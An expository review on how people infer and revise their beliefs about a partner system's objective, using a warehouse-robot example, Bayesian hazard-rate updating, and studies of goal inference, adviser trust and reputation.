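# How people revise their mental models when a partner system's objectives change

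## What does it mean to have a mental model of a system's objective?

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about how a partner behaves and why, used to predict what the partner will do next. The partner can be a colleague, an autopilot, a robot or an AI program. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of small-scale models of reality in the mind, and credits Philip Johnson-Laird with turning it into a theory in the early 1980s.

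A system's objective is the result that its design, training or instructions direct its behaviour towards, as distinct from how well it achieves that result. An objective change is a switch to a different objective while a person is working with the system. A person who misses the switch keeps predicting the old behaviour. Psychologists, aviation researchers and computer scientists have all studied how people revise their beliefs about a partner, but they have seldom done so by directly changing a machine's objective.

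Definitions of a mental model have long included the system's purpose. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed how engineering and psychology used the term and proposed a functional definition: a mental model lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do. They worried that the term might otherwise mean no more than "knowledge", and admitted that their definition only partly solved this problem. Still, the definition provides a test by which a belief about a system's objective counts as part of the model if it changes what the person expects to happen.

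### Objective, ability and behaviour

For example, a warehouse robot might carry goods from the shelves to a packing bench by one of two routes. The short route crosses a steep ramp and takes two minutes. The long route is flat and takes three minutes, but uses much less charge. The robot is set to minimise delivery time, so it nearly always takes the ramp. A packer who has worked beside it for months believes that it prioritises speed (its objective), can climb the ramp with a full load (its ability), and will bring the next order over the ramp (its behaviour in a given case). Then someone sets the robot to minimise energy use, and the next order arrives by the flat route.

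The packer sees only a slow delivery, which could mean that the robot now saves energy, that its motor is too worn to manage the ramp, or that someone left a pallet in the way. The packer should call a technician if the motor is worn, move the pallet if one is in the way, and plan the day around three-minute deliveries if the objective has changed. If the robot now saves energy, the packer should also expect it to crawl along the straights and perhaps to wait until it can carry two orders at once, whereas a pallet on the ramp would give no reason to expect either. A change of objective can also have no visible effect for a while, because on some errands the quickest route also uses the least energy.

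People seem to hold separate beliefs about a system's objective and its ability. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) gave 400 online participants a simulated drone that searched for targets in fair or foul weather. Some drones were more capable than others, and some took risks for a larger gain while others were cautious. No drone changed its objective during the study, and the researchers told participants that the drone's objective might differ from their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated the more capable drones at 0.52 for capability and the less capable ones at 0.29. They rated the risk-taking drones at 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones at 0.42.

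Participants did not always separate their partner's objective from its ability. Xie and colleagues told half the participants that another person was steering the drone. In that half, about 53 per cent of those who had the less capable, cautious partner took it for a capable, cautious one, and only 25 per cent identified it correctly. The researchers suggest that a cautious drone picks easier jobs and so succeeds more often, which hides its lack of ability.

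A person's beliefs about a partner system can differ from the facts. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) uses separate symbols for the two. One stands for the AI system's own model, which covers its objectives, the state of the world and how the world responds to action. The other stands for the human's estimate of that model. Setting a robot to save energy changes the robot's model but not the human's estimate of it. Revision here means updating that estimate to match the changed model.

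Each member of a team has their own such estimate. Team members have what researchers call a shared mental model when they hold similar beliefs about their task and one another, which helps them anticipate each other's needs. Andrews and colleagues cite a field study of 71 military combat teams in which this similarity predicted performance, but they also distinguish similarity from accuracy. Two packers who both think the robot is hurrying share a model, but that model is wrong if the robot's objective changed this morning without their knowing. They still agree after the change, so agreement between colleagues is poor evidence that either of them is up to date.

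### How an objective can change

A user can change the objective deliberately, as when the shift manager picks "save energy" from a menu. The change can also happen automatically, under a rule someone wrote earlier, such as one to stop minimising time when the charge falls below 30 per cent. A developer can introduce it in an overnight update that gives more weight to saving energy. An intruder can impose it, for instance by breaking into the control software and setting the robot to delay one customer's orders.

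Any of these changes may be announced or silent, and the same change can be announced to one person but not another. The manager who made the change from the menu knows about it, but the packer at the bench may not. An update may come with release notes that nobody on the warehouse floor reads. Intruders mostly keep quiet unless they want a ransom.

If a notice announces the new objective and the packer believes it, the packer does not have to infer the change from slow deliveries. The packer still has to work out what "minimise energy" means for the next order, and may accept the notice completely but keep scheduling the bench around two-minute deliveries out of habit.

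### What one detour is worth

Without an announcement, the packer has to infer the robot's objective from what it does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start with a similar puzzle about a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the same place, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand nobody noticed and set off on the next. They propose that observers choose among such explanations by inverse planning, which means inferring a goal from actions by asking which goal would make those actions sensible. Formally, the observer combines the probability of the actions under each goal with how probable that goal was beforehand.

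That is Bayes' rule, and for two rival objectives it is easiest to handle as odds. Write "energy" for the new objective and "time" for the old one:

P(energy | detour) / P(time | detour) = [P(detour | energy) / P(detour | time)] × [P(energy) / P(time)]

The last bracket is the prior odds, what the packer believed before the detour. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed action is under one objective than under the other. An action is diagnostic, meaning it helps tell the two objectives apart, when its likelihood ratio is far from one.

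Suppose the packer gives a 2 per cent chance that someone has changed the objective since yesterday, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. That figure depends on the hazard rate, the probability that the objective changes between one observation and the next. Suppose also that, when there is a queue at the ramp, an energy-saving robot takes the flat route on 80 per cent of trips and a time-saving one on 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. After the packer sees the robot take the flat route once, the odds are 16 to 49, a probability of about 25 per cent that the objective has changed. The packer should still think, at odds of roughly three to one, that the robot is trying to save time. Someone who doesn't change their mind after one odd delivery may therefore be reasoning well.

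A second detour would raise the probability to about 84 per cent, but only if the two detours are independent evidence. They wouldn't be if a pallet were blocking the ramp, because it would cause every detour until somebody moved it. Suppose the packer initially thought a pallet was twice as likely as a new objective, and that a pallet always forces a detour. Each detour would then multiply the odds of a new objective against a pallet by 0.8, so no number of detours would make a new objective more likely than a pallet. An action can therefore help a lot in distinguishing one pair of explanations and very little in distinguishing another. The packer could settle the question by walking over to look at the ramp.

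Even small children use this trade-off between goals and obstacles. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, showed infants computer-animated figures and timed how long they looked, on the principle that infants look longer at what they did not expect. Twelve-month-olds inferred a hidden obstacle from the way a figure moved and a goal from an action they had not seen completed, but nine-month-olds made neither inference.

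The result of the robot calculation depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which is a belief about the robot's ability. Baker and colleagues assume that agents pick the best action only with some probability, so an occasional poor choice does not rule a goal out. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, argue that people often treat a robot's actions as optimal for whatever objective they think it has. A packer who assumed the robot always acted optimally, and saw that the ramp was clear, would replace the 5 per cent with zero and conclude from one detour that the objective had changed. A packer who thought the robot clumsy, and expected it to take the flat route on 40 per cent of trips even with its objective unchanged, would have a likelihood ratio of only 2. After seeing the same detour, this packer would put the probability of a changed objective at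 about 4 per cent.

Real observers probably fall somewhere between the two. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) compared people's goal inferences in two puzzle settings with the output of several models. The models that came closest to people's inferences were those in which the agent could slip in an action, make a bad plan, or be confused about the goal itself.

### How researchers measure a mental model

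Nobody can observe the packer's mental model directly, so researchers infer it from belief reports ("What is the robot trying to do?"), predictions ("Which way will it come next?"), trust ratings, and reliance. Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that a system will help them achieve their goals. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting its advice, whatever they believe.

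Belief reports are the most direct measure, and they let researchers ask about goals and failures separately. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), participants rated and ranked four possible goals for a robot that could not finish its task, and separately judged the cause of the failure, with options such as a mechanical fault or a wait for permission. However, Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and that a question can itself alter the model by directing attention to something new. For example, a packer who is asked whether the robot's objective has changed may be considering that possibility for the first time.

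Predictions avoid some of this, but a person can predict correctly for the wrong reason. A packer who thinks a pallet is blocking the ramp will also predict that the robot will take the flat route. A prediction reveals a belief about the objective only if it concerns a case where the explanations lead to different predictions, such as a trip when the ramp is plainly clear. Xie and colleagues partly did this by asking people each round where the drone would go and whether it would succeed there.

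Reliance is a useful measure because it is what matters in practice, but much besides a person's mental model affects it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI but relied on it heavily because it was available at two in the morning and did not judge them. People may also hand over a task to learn something. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants chose their role on moves with an obvious answer to see what the AI would do. A log would record those choices as reliance, though they were closer to tests. Behaviour can still reveal beliefs that nobody asked about. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that the way people steered an avatar past a virtual agent gave information about how they saw the agent.

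Trust ratings are quick to collect but are the least informative measure of objectives, since a single number cannot record which objective the person has in mind. Xie and colleagues found that a statistical model using only overall trust predicted delegation clearly worse than one that also included inferred capability and intention. The effect of inferred intention depended on how well it fit the participant's own wishes. Risk-seeking participants delegated more to a drone they thought was risk-seeking, while cautious participants delegated less to such a drone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and likewise hold that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, by accepting its correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice.

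The measures can disagree within one experiment. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant whose suggestions included planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group scored higher on a quiz about how the assistant worked and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions.

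### What most experiments change

Xie and colleagues noted in 2019 that most earlier work on trust in robots had dealt with performance, particularly capability. In the wider experimental record, most available studies likewise change a system's accuracy, its mode (a setting that determines which target an automated system pursues and how it responds to input) or its version. Others keep the system the same and observe how people learn about it. In Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues' *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2021), 89 online players guessed words from an unchanging AI agent's hints, then answered a survey about how it worked. Those who played ten rounds understood the agent no more accurately than those who played five. In a think-aloud study with 11 people, some explained away the agent's strange hints, while others immediately blamed the agent and were slow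 to consider that they had misread it.

People's beliefs about an AI's ability can carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the task changed and participants reported how accurate they thought the AI was. When their last estimate on one task was one standard deviation higher, their first estimate on the next was, on average, about a third of a standard deviation higher. Once the researchers accounted for those last estimates, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no separate effect. Impressions of a system's purpose probably linger in a similar way, but the experiment did not ask about purpose.

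To revise a belief about a system's objective, a person must first think of the new objective as a possibility, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Noticing a drop in accuracy does not require this step, which would make unannounced changes in objective harder to catch. However, a new objective can alter many behaviours at once and so supply more evidence. Xie and colleagues found that people carried beliefs about capability and intention over to new tasks separately, each more strongly where it was relevant, which counts against treating one as a stand-in for the other.

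Mode changes come closest to a change in objective, because a new mode often gives the system a new target. But trained operators usually know the possible modes in advance and only have to work out which one is active. Version changes can alter a system's ability and objective at the same time. If a study records only whether people accept the new version's advice, researchers can't tell whether people revised their beliefs about its ability or its objective.

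## How fast should an ideal observer change its mind about a partner's goal?

An ideal observer is a hypothetical reasoner who draws the best conclusion the evidence allows, given stated assumptions about how the partner behaves. Researchers need this benchmark to judge whether someone is slow to change their mind, because a packer who still expects the ramp after three odd deliveries could be either stubborn or right. The earlier calculation about one detour assumed a fixed 2 per cent chance that someone had changed the robot's objective. When the packer and robot work together over many trips, the packer has to allow for that possibility again before each one.

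### Updating when the objective can change

Let p be the probability that the packer gives to the old objective, saving time, and let h be the hazard rate. Before each trip, the packer allows for a switch:

p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h

The first term covers the case in which the robot was saving time and still is. The second covers the case in which it was saving energy and someone has set it back. The packer then watches the trip and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, here the probability of the action under the old objective divided by its probability under the new one:

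new odds on the old objective = likelihood ratio × p′ / (1 − p′)

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived this update for an observer who must decide which of two sources is producing a stream of noisy data. The update is optimal when the source has a fixed probability of switching at each step. If h is zero, the first step leaves p unchanged, and the observer weights all the evidence so far equally. If h is 0.5, p′ is always 0.5 and only the latest observation counts.

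The same step works for more than two goals. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) describes a filter that estimates where a remote operator wants to drive a robot. It sets the probability that the current goal persists to 1 − Δ and divides Δ equally among the other N − 1 goals.

### Ten trips one way, then a switch

Suppose each trip gives weaker evidence than it did when there was a queue at the ramp. A robot saving time takes the ramp on 75 per cent of trips, and a robot saving energy takes it on 25 per cent. Each ramp trip therefore favours the old objective, saving time, by 3 to 1, and each flat trip favours the new one, saving energy, by the same ratio. The packer starts at even odds and sees ten ramp trips in a row. Then someone changes the setting, and the robot starts taking the flat route.

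A packer who assumes that objectives never change (h = 0) multiplies the odds by 3 ten times and reaches 59,049 to 1. Each flat trip divides the odds by 3, so ten flat trips only bring the packer back to even odds. An eleventh makes "energy" the more likely objective, but the packer, reasoning correctly from the assumption, still has to conclude that the robot was saving energy all along.

With h = 0.05, or one switch every twenty trips on average, confidence in the old objective reaches 0.96 after four ramp trips and then levels off at about 0.97. It stops rising because the observer lowers its confidence before each trip to allow for a possible switch, and the trip restores only what was lost. Confidence then falls to 0.81, 0.54 and 0.28 after the first three flat trips.

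| Hazard rate | Confidence in the old objective after ten ramp trips | Confidence after three flat trips | Flat trips needed to make the new objective likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99998 | 0.9995 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.974 | 0.28 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.893 | 0.15 | 1 |

Most of the difference is between the first two rows. A packer who allows for even a 1 per cent chance of a switch on each trip needs four flat trips instead of eleven.

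The length of the history also soon stops mattering. Glaze and colleagues showed that the odds an observer carries forward level off at (1 − h)/h, which is 19 to 1 when h is 0.05. A packer who has seen a thousand ramp trips should therefore be no more confident than one who has seen ten, and should change their mind just as quickly. With h = 0, the same packer would need a thousand flat trips to get back to even odds. A long history can still slow an ideal observer down, because months without a switch are evidence that switches are rare, which justifies a lower h.

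Quick revision can cause false alarms, because a robot whose setting nobody has touched still takes the flat route on a quarter of its trips. Any given three trips have a 1 in 64 chance of all being flat, and a packer using h = 0.05 would then wrongly conclude that the objective had changed. With h = 0.20, one flat trip after a run of ramp trips is enough. In Glaze and colleagues' analysis, the trade-off between detecting real changes quickly and avoiding false alarms is most severe when the evidence is weak and becomes less so as the evidence gets stronger. With the likelihood ratio of 16 from the queue example and h = 0.05, two detours would lower even the most confident packer's belief in the old objective to about 0.07, and few unchanged robots would make two such detours by chance.

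The right speed therefore depends on how often the setting changes, and people can update too quickly or too slowly. Participants in Glaze and colleagues' experiments adjusted to different hazard rates, though imperfectly. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* compared people's choices in a changeable environment with those of an ideal observer and two simpler rules. Every participant was less accurate than the ideal observer. About 77 per cent did better than a rule that weighed all past evidence equally, as if nothing changed, and 88 per cent did better than one that used only the latest observation. The task used abstract evidence and no partner, so it tests how people weigh evidence more than how they form beliefs about what somebody wants.

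### Trips that reveal nothing

When the quickest route also uses the least energy, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing the partner take it doesn't change the odds. A packer could watch fifty such trips with perfect attention and learn nothing about whether someone had changed the setting.

An ideal observer still allows for a switch during this time. With h = 0.05, a packer who begins at 0.974 should be down to about 0.67 after ten uninformative trips. A single flat trip on the next ordinary errand would then lower that to 0.38. So an ideal observer becomes less certain, and easier to convince, even without new evidence. An experimenter testing whether people are slow should therefore count from the first diagnostic action after the switch, because nobody could have known about the switch before then.

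*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots based on the same fact. It defines a critical decision point as a situation in which different goals would lead a person to different next actions. The method finds these points by calculating how likely each action is under each goal and adding up the differences between every pair of goals. For example, cooks mix batter for both pancakes and muffins, so watching a cook mix batter does little to show which one they are making. The robot chooses its own actions so that the person soon reaches a critical decision point. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than robots using other methods. However, the method assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout, so it speeds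 up the first identification of a goal but does not address revision.

### How people compare with the benchmark

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals this way when they watch something move. They compared people's judgments with four models of an observer. In M1, the goal is fixed and any detour is noise. In M2, the goal can change after any step, with an adjustable probability that corresponds to h. Setting that probability to 0 gives M1. In M3, there is one final goal but there can be a subgoal along the way. The fourth model is a simple heuristic that ignores the history and picks the goal that the latest move approached, which is equivalent to M2 with the probability of change set to 1.

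In the first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots cross a room containing a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The instructions described the dots as aliens, each heading for a goal, and did not announce any changes of goal. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was at that moment. The paths varied, and some made most sense if the alien had changed its goal.

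The most informative animations had a gap in the wall. An alien heading for B would have gone straight through the gap, so when one walked around the wall instead, participants counted this against B. A few steps later, the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier detour, whereas the heuristic gave them about equal probability. If the alien's next step was clearly towards B, participants switched to B immediately, but M1 still gave A a higher probability because it gave full weight to all the old evidence. Only M2 closely matched participants' judgments at both points.

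Across all 99 animations, M2's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.96 for the heuristic, 0.93 for M3 and 0.82 for M1. M2's small lead over the heuristic came mostly from the few animations in which the latest moves fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path favoured one. M2 fitted best with a change parameter of 0.25, meaning a one in four chance of a new goal after each step.

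These participants were not slow, and 0.25 is a higher hazard rate than any in the table above. But nearby values fitted almost as well, so the estimate is loose. The animations also had no true rate of change to compare it with, so the experiment cannot show whether people revised their beliefs at the right speed. It supports the narrower claim that people combine old and new evidence roughly as the update prescribes for some hazard rate.

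The second experiment showed 16 people whole paths and asked what goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. M2 again did best, with a correlation of 0.95. M1 and M3 fell to 0.57 and 0.58 because they produce the same answer for every point on a path. The best-fitting change parameter rose to 0.65, and Baker and colleagues suggest that judging goals in hindsight may have encouraged people to see changes. If so, the hazard rate people seem to use depends partly on the question they are asked, and a value from one task may not apply to another.

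People can also see an indirect route without inferring that the goal has changed. In the third experiment, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. When the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, participants expected it to do so again. M3 predicted their answers well (0.96), but M1 did not (−0.03). A version of M2 extended for this task reached only 0.54, because it treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more such changes. Similarly, a warehouse robot that passes the charging bay on every trip probably has a regular stop there. A packer who took each visit as a sign of a new objective would predict its next trip badly.

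Baker and colleagues think that participants may have worked out the kind of goal from the animations as a whole. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also best explained the aliens' movements. An ideal observer would also have to work out the kind of goal, since the update above assumes that goals can change and is only a way to judge whether one has.

These experiments made the observer's job easy. Participants looked down on a simple maze, and each alien left a visible trail, so nobody had to remember where it had been. In the first two experiments, labels marked every possible goal. Participants watched each alien only briefly, so they had little time to form habits like those the packer built up over months. In the first experiment, the researchers also compared the models with ratings averaged across participants. An average can change smoothly even if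 some participants switch at once and others do not change their ratings at all.

Later work also supports the general approach. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) examined how actions, their timing and whether a goal was achievable affected people's inferences. Its Bayesian model, with a prior based on how easy each goal was, closely matched people's answers.

### When the observer is an algorithm

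Engineers face the same problem with the roles reversed when they build a robot that must infer what a person wants. The same mathematics applies whether the observer is a person or a machine. Pride and fatigue do not affect an algorithm, so if it is slow to update after the person's goal changes, the cause must lie in its assumptions, method or data.

Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, measured the effect of assuming that a target's destination is fixed. In their simulation, a target moved across a map with 45 possible destinations and chose a new one at random after every 30 to 100 steps, without any signal. Over 500 trials, a filter that assumed a fixed destination gave the true one an average probability of 0.17. Allowing for switching, with the rest of the filter unchanged, raised this to 0.31. In one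 run, the fixed-goal filter identified the first destination but failed to react when the target turned towards the second. By the third, it favoured a destination in the opposite direction to the target's motion.

Yin and colleagues also tried letting the fixed-goal filter re-estimate how erratic the target was. This did not help (0.16), because the filter could not distinguish a change of destination from erratic movement. M1 had the same problem in Baker and colleagues' first experiment, where it could account for detours only by assuming a sloppy walker. Similarly, a packer who is sure that the robot's objective is fixed may mistake a new objective for a fault and call a technician about a working motor. This packer may weigh the evidence correctly and still be very slow to recognize the change. Learning that the setting can change would help more than reasoning more carefully about each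 delivery.

Allowing for change can also reduce accuracy. Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, used a maze game in which two cops must corner the same robber, and one of them sometimes changes target without telling the other. Ordinary Bayesian updating can produce so much confidence in one target that the second cop adapts too late. Sarratt and Jhala therefore blended each updated belief with the starting belief, in which all targets were equally likely. With two targets, this has much the same effect as a hazard rate. The blended version recognised a switch sooner in six of ten test cases. In one maze, with a teammate that switched once, the average delay fell from 18.7 actions to 11.8. In some mazes, though, it identified the right target less often overall, which Sarratt and Jhala attribute to the teammate's random missteps.

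Recent methods handle old evidence in other ways. *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) keeps only a moving window of observations and discards anything older. In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise from the last three seconds of a robot's motion that its human operator has redirected it. As evidence of a redirection builds up, the system moves its belief away from the old target faster, much as if the hazard rate had risen for a moment. An estimator that assumes constant intent can get stuck on the first target, while one that infers switches too readily can swing back and forth when the motion is ambiguous. They designed the system to avoid both failures. In simulated test data, the network detected 96.9 per cent of changes in where the operator was driving and 99.1 per cent of changes in which object the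 operator was reaching for, all within half a second. In 20 recorded episodes with a real robot, the new system settled on the correct target earlier than its predecessor in only 65 per cent, though the average improvement across all 20 was 1.73 seconds.

An observer that assumes goals can change can still be slow to recognise a new one. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, simulated a person who starts one recipe and switches to another while a robot helps, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. A standard recursive Bayesian filter, which assumes that goals can change, was slower than their own method to identify the new recipe. They then tried both methods on a real robot, with one of the researchers cooking and switching from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The filter identified the smoothie correctly but had difficulty identifying the parfait until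 the last step. This was a single demonstration, but it agrees with the simulations.

Ghose and colleagues blame two features of the filter. It uses only a short history of actions, so it cannot identify which earlier steps, such as fetching the berries, also belong to the new recipe. It is also passive, so it gets no useful evidence until the person happens to do something revealing. Their robot tracks several sets of past actions that may still be relevant, and it infers a switch when none of those sets fits any recipe. It then carries out steps that many recipes share. Since nobody can repeat a step in this task, the person is left with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

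## How well do people track another person whose intentions change?

Some experiments with human partners come close to testing a change of objective. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) had one volunteer advise another in a game, with a financial incentive to help him at some points and mislead him at others. The player had to infer from the results of the advice whether the adviser was currently trying to help him.

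### An adviser with his own incentives

Sixteen pairs of young men, who met for the first time on the day of the experiment, sat facing each other. In each pair, one man was the player, who predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green on each of 192 trials. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which gave the more likely colour a 55, 65 or 75 per cent chance. The other man was the adviser, who received a more accurate hint, correct 80 per cent of the time, and then held up a blue or green card to recommend a colour. They could not communicate in any other way. The player gained a point for a correct prediction and lost one for a wrong or missed prediction.

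The player earned a bonus of 10 Swiss francs for finishing above 65 points, or 20 for finishing above 115. The adviser earned 20 francs if the player's final score was between 35 and 50, or 10 francs if it was between 95 and 110. An adviser who wanted the larger bonus therefore had reason to help until the score reached 35 and then mislead the player to keep it below 50. If the player realized this and got past 50, the adviser's best remaining plan was to help until 95 and then mislead again. The player could not see the adviser's target ranges, but the researchers had truthfully told the player that the adviser had undisclosed incentives and that his intentions might change during the game.

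An adviser who only wants money has the same objective throughout, and the score determines whether helping or misleading the player earns more. But the player has to predict whether the adviser's next card is meant to help or mislead, so for the player, a switch from helping to misleading works like a change of objective.

Advisers chose their own strategies, so not all of them switched from helping to misleading. Nine of the 16 did, as the payments encouraged, and their cards were right on 74 per cent of trials. Four said afterwards that they had meant to help throughout, and their cards were right on 85 per cent. Three tried to confuse the player from the start, and their cards were right on 56 per cent.

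A helpful adviser's card should be right 80 per cent of the time and a misleading adviser's 20 per cent, so a misleading adviser is four times as likely as a helpful one to give a wrong card. After a long run of right cards, an ideal observer who allowed a 5 per cent chance of a switch before each trial would decide that the adviser had become misleading after two wrong cards in a row. Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models to see which best reproduced the players' choices, but did not score the players against a benchmark of this kind.

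### How suspected instability speeds up learning

The models differed in how they assumed that players learn from each card. All of them used some version of this update:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The estimate is the probability that the adviser's card is right, and the outcome is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Researchers first used rules of this kind to describe how people learn about rewards. Brain imaging suggests that people learn about an adviser's reliability in a similar way, in parallel with learning about the rewards.

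In the simplest model, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learning rate never changes. In the most complex, the player also keeps a running estimate of how unstable the adviser's intentions are, which the researchers call volatility. His learning rate depends on how precise the new evidence is compared with his existing belief. If he suspects that the adviser's intentions are shifting, what he learned from earlier cards is a less precise guide to the next one, so his learning rate rises. An intermediate model adjusts for uncertainty but treats volatility as fixed, as if the player had ignored the warning.

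Suppose a player thinks the adviser's cards are right 90 per cent of the time, and then sees three wrong ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, his estimate falls to 81 per cent after the first wrong card and 66 per cent after the third. With a rate of 0.4, it falls to 54 per cent after the first and 19 per cent after the third. (The fitted model works on a transformed scale, but the effect is the same.) Volatility affects the player's estimate much as the hazard rate affects the ideal observer's, except that the player has to learn the volatility as he goes.

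The model with changing volatility explained players' choices best. By the researchers' estimate, the version in which players combined the advice with the pie chart had a 78 per cent chance of having produced a randomly chosen player's choices, and no rival had more than about 4 per cent. On eight extra trials, the researchers asked players to call the adviser helpful, misleading or uninformative, and the answers matched this model's estimates but not those of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Players also acted on their estimates more consistently when they seemed to think the adviser's intentions were stable.

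None of the nine advisers who switched earned the 20-franc bonus, which went only to advisers who had been confusing from the start. This also suggests that players usually noticed a switch before it could help the adviser much.

One player, whose adviser turned misleading about halfway through, noticed the change but revised his estimates much more slowly than another player in the same position. His initial beliefs had fitted the adviser's early behaviour, and he expected little to change, like the packer who assumes a hazard rate close to zero.

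The experiment shows more about how players learned than about how well they learned. On average, players predicted correctly on 73 per cent of trials, while the advisers' cards were right on 74 per cent, so players did no better than if they had followed every card. That comparison is a little unfair, because an adviser could more easily have misled a player who followed every card. The models also didn't account for how players reasoned about what the adviser expected them to do. There were only 16 players, all men, so the differences between individuals are suggestive at best.

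### The blindfolded adviser

Each pair also played a version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his card from one of six decks. Each deck was right either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. The player could see which deck the card came from and knew that the decks differed in accuracy. He did not know how much they differed, or that each deck's accuracy stayed the same. The advice could still become better or worse from one trial to the next, but nobody intended it to.

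Players predicted correctly on only 64 per cent of these trials, when ignoring the cards and always backing the likelier colour on the pie chart would have scored 65 per cent on average. A player who had learned the decks could have reached about 80 per cent by following the good ones and betting against the bad ones. Players also gave less weight to the cards than to an adviser who could see.

Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice, and do better with it, when someone gives it intentionally. That may be right, but players in the blindfold version also had six sources to learn about instead of one. Models that tracked volatility outperformed simpler ones in this version too, so people do not seem to need a partner with intentions to track instability.

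Later studies with similar tasks support the basic finding. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020), participants tracked the volatility of both an adviser's recommendations and the odds of a card's colour. Volatility made them less accurate, less likely to take advice and less willing to bet on their answers. *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (2025) found that estimated volatility affected learning about an adviser's trustworthiness (coupling strength 0.46) less than learning about reward odds (0.62). This result gives no evidence that people are especially good at noticing when someone's intentions change.

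### When a reputation gets in the way

Diaconescu's players knew nothing about their adviser's character, but Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005), in *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, gave participants vivid biographies of three fictional partners. According to Delgado and Dilmore (2008), in *Social and Emotional Influences on Decision Making and the Brain*, the "good" partner had saved a woman from a fire in a club, the "bad" one had tried to sell tiles from the space shuttle Columbia on auction sites, and the "neutral" one had missed a flight that crashed.

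Participants then played 24 rounds of a trust game with each partner. In each round they could keep a dollar or share it. A shared dollar tripled, and the partner either split the money or kept it all. Every partner split it half the time, whatever the biography had suggested. No partner changed during the game, so participants had to learn from playing that the biography did not predict the partner's choices.

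After the game, participants rated the three partners as about equally trustworthy. But they had shared more often with the good partner from the start through the last rounds. Sharing a dollar brought back $1.50 half the time, or 75 cents on average, so each dollar shared cost them about 25 cents. In brain scans, activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in learning from rewards, differed between good and bad outcomes with the neutral partner, but only weakly with the bad partner and not at all with the good one. Delgado and colleagues suggest that prior impressions of character can make people rely less on feedback.

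The ratings complicate this conclusion because, if participants no longer thought the good partner more trustworthy, they had revised their mental model and only their reliance lagged behind. They may also have liked being generous to a hero. Delgado and Dilmore themselves mention that people will accept lower wages from an employer whose mission they admire.

A partner who splits the money half the time also provides poor evidence. A participant might consider only two possibilities, a generous partner who splits the money 80 per cent of the time and a selfish one who does so 20 per cent of the time. Each split favours "generous" by 4 to 1 and each refusal favours "selfish" by 4 to 1, so twelve of each cancel out. After all 24 rounds, this participant would believe exactly what the biography had suggested, despite weighing the evidence correctly. To learn the truth, they would have to consider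 a third kind of partner, one who splits the money half the time.

Stenzel, Weiß and Hein (2025), in *A Negative Reputation Reduces Trust Despite Trustworthy Behavior*, introduced anonymous partners as cooperative or individualistic by showing participants a score for how much each partner valued other people's gains. Over 20 rounds, the partner then returned money either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, which could match or contradict the introduction. Participants did not know that the researchers had scripted the partners' decisions. Participants' trust fell when a supposedly cooperative partner behaved selfishly, but they remained less willing to trust a partner with a bad reputation even after that partner had behaved cooperatively.

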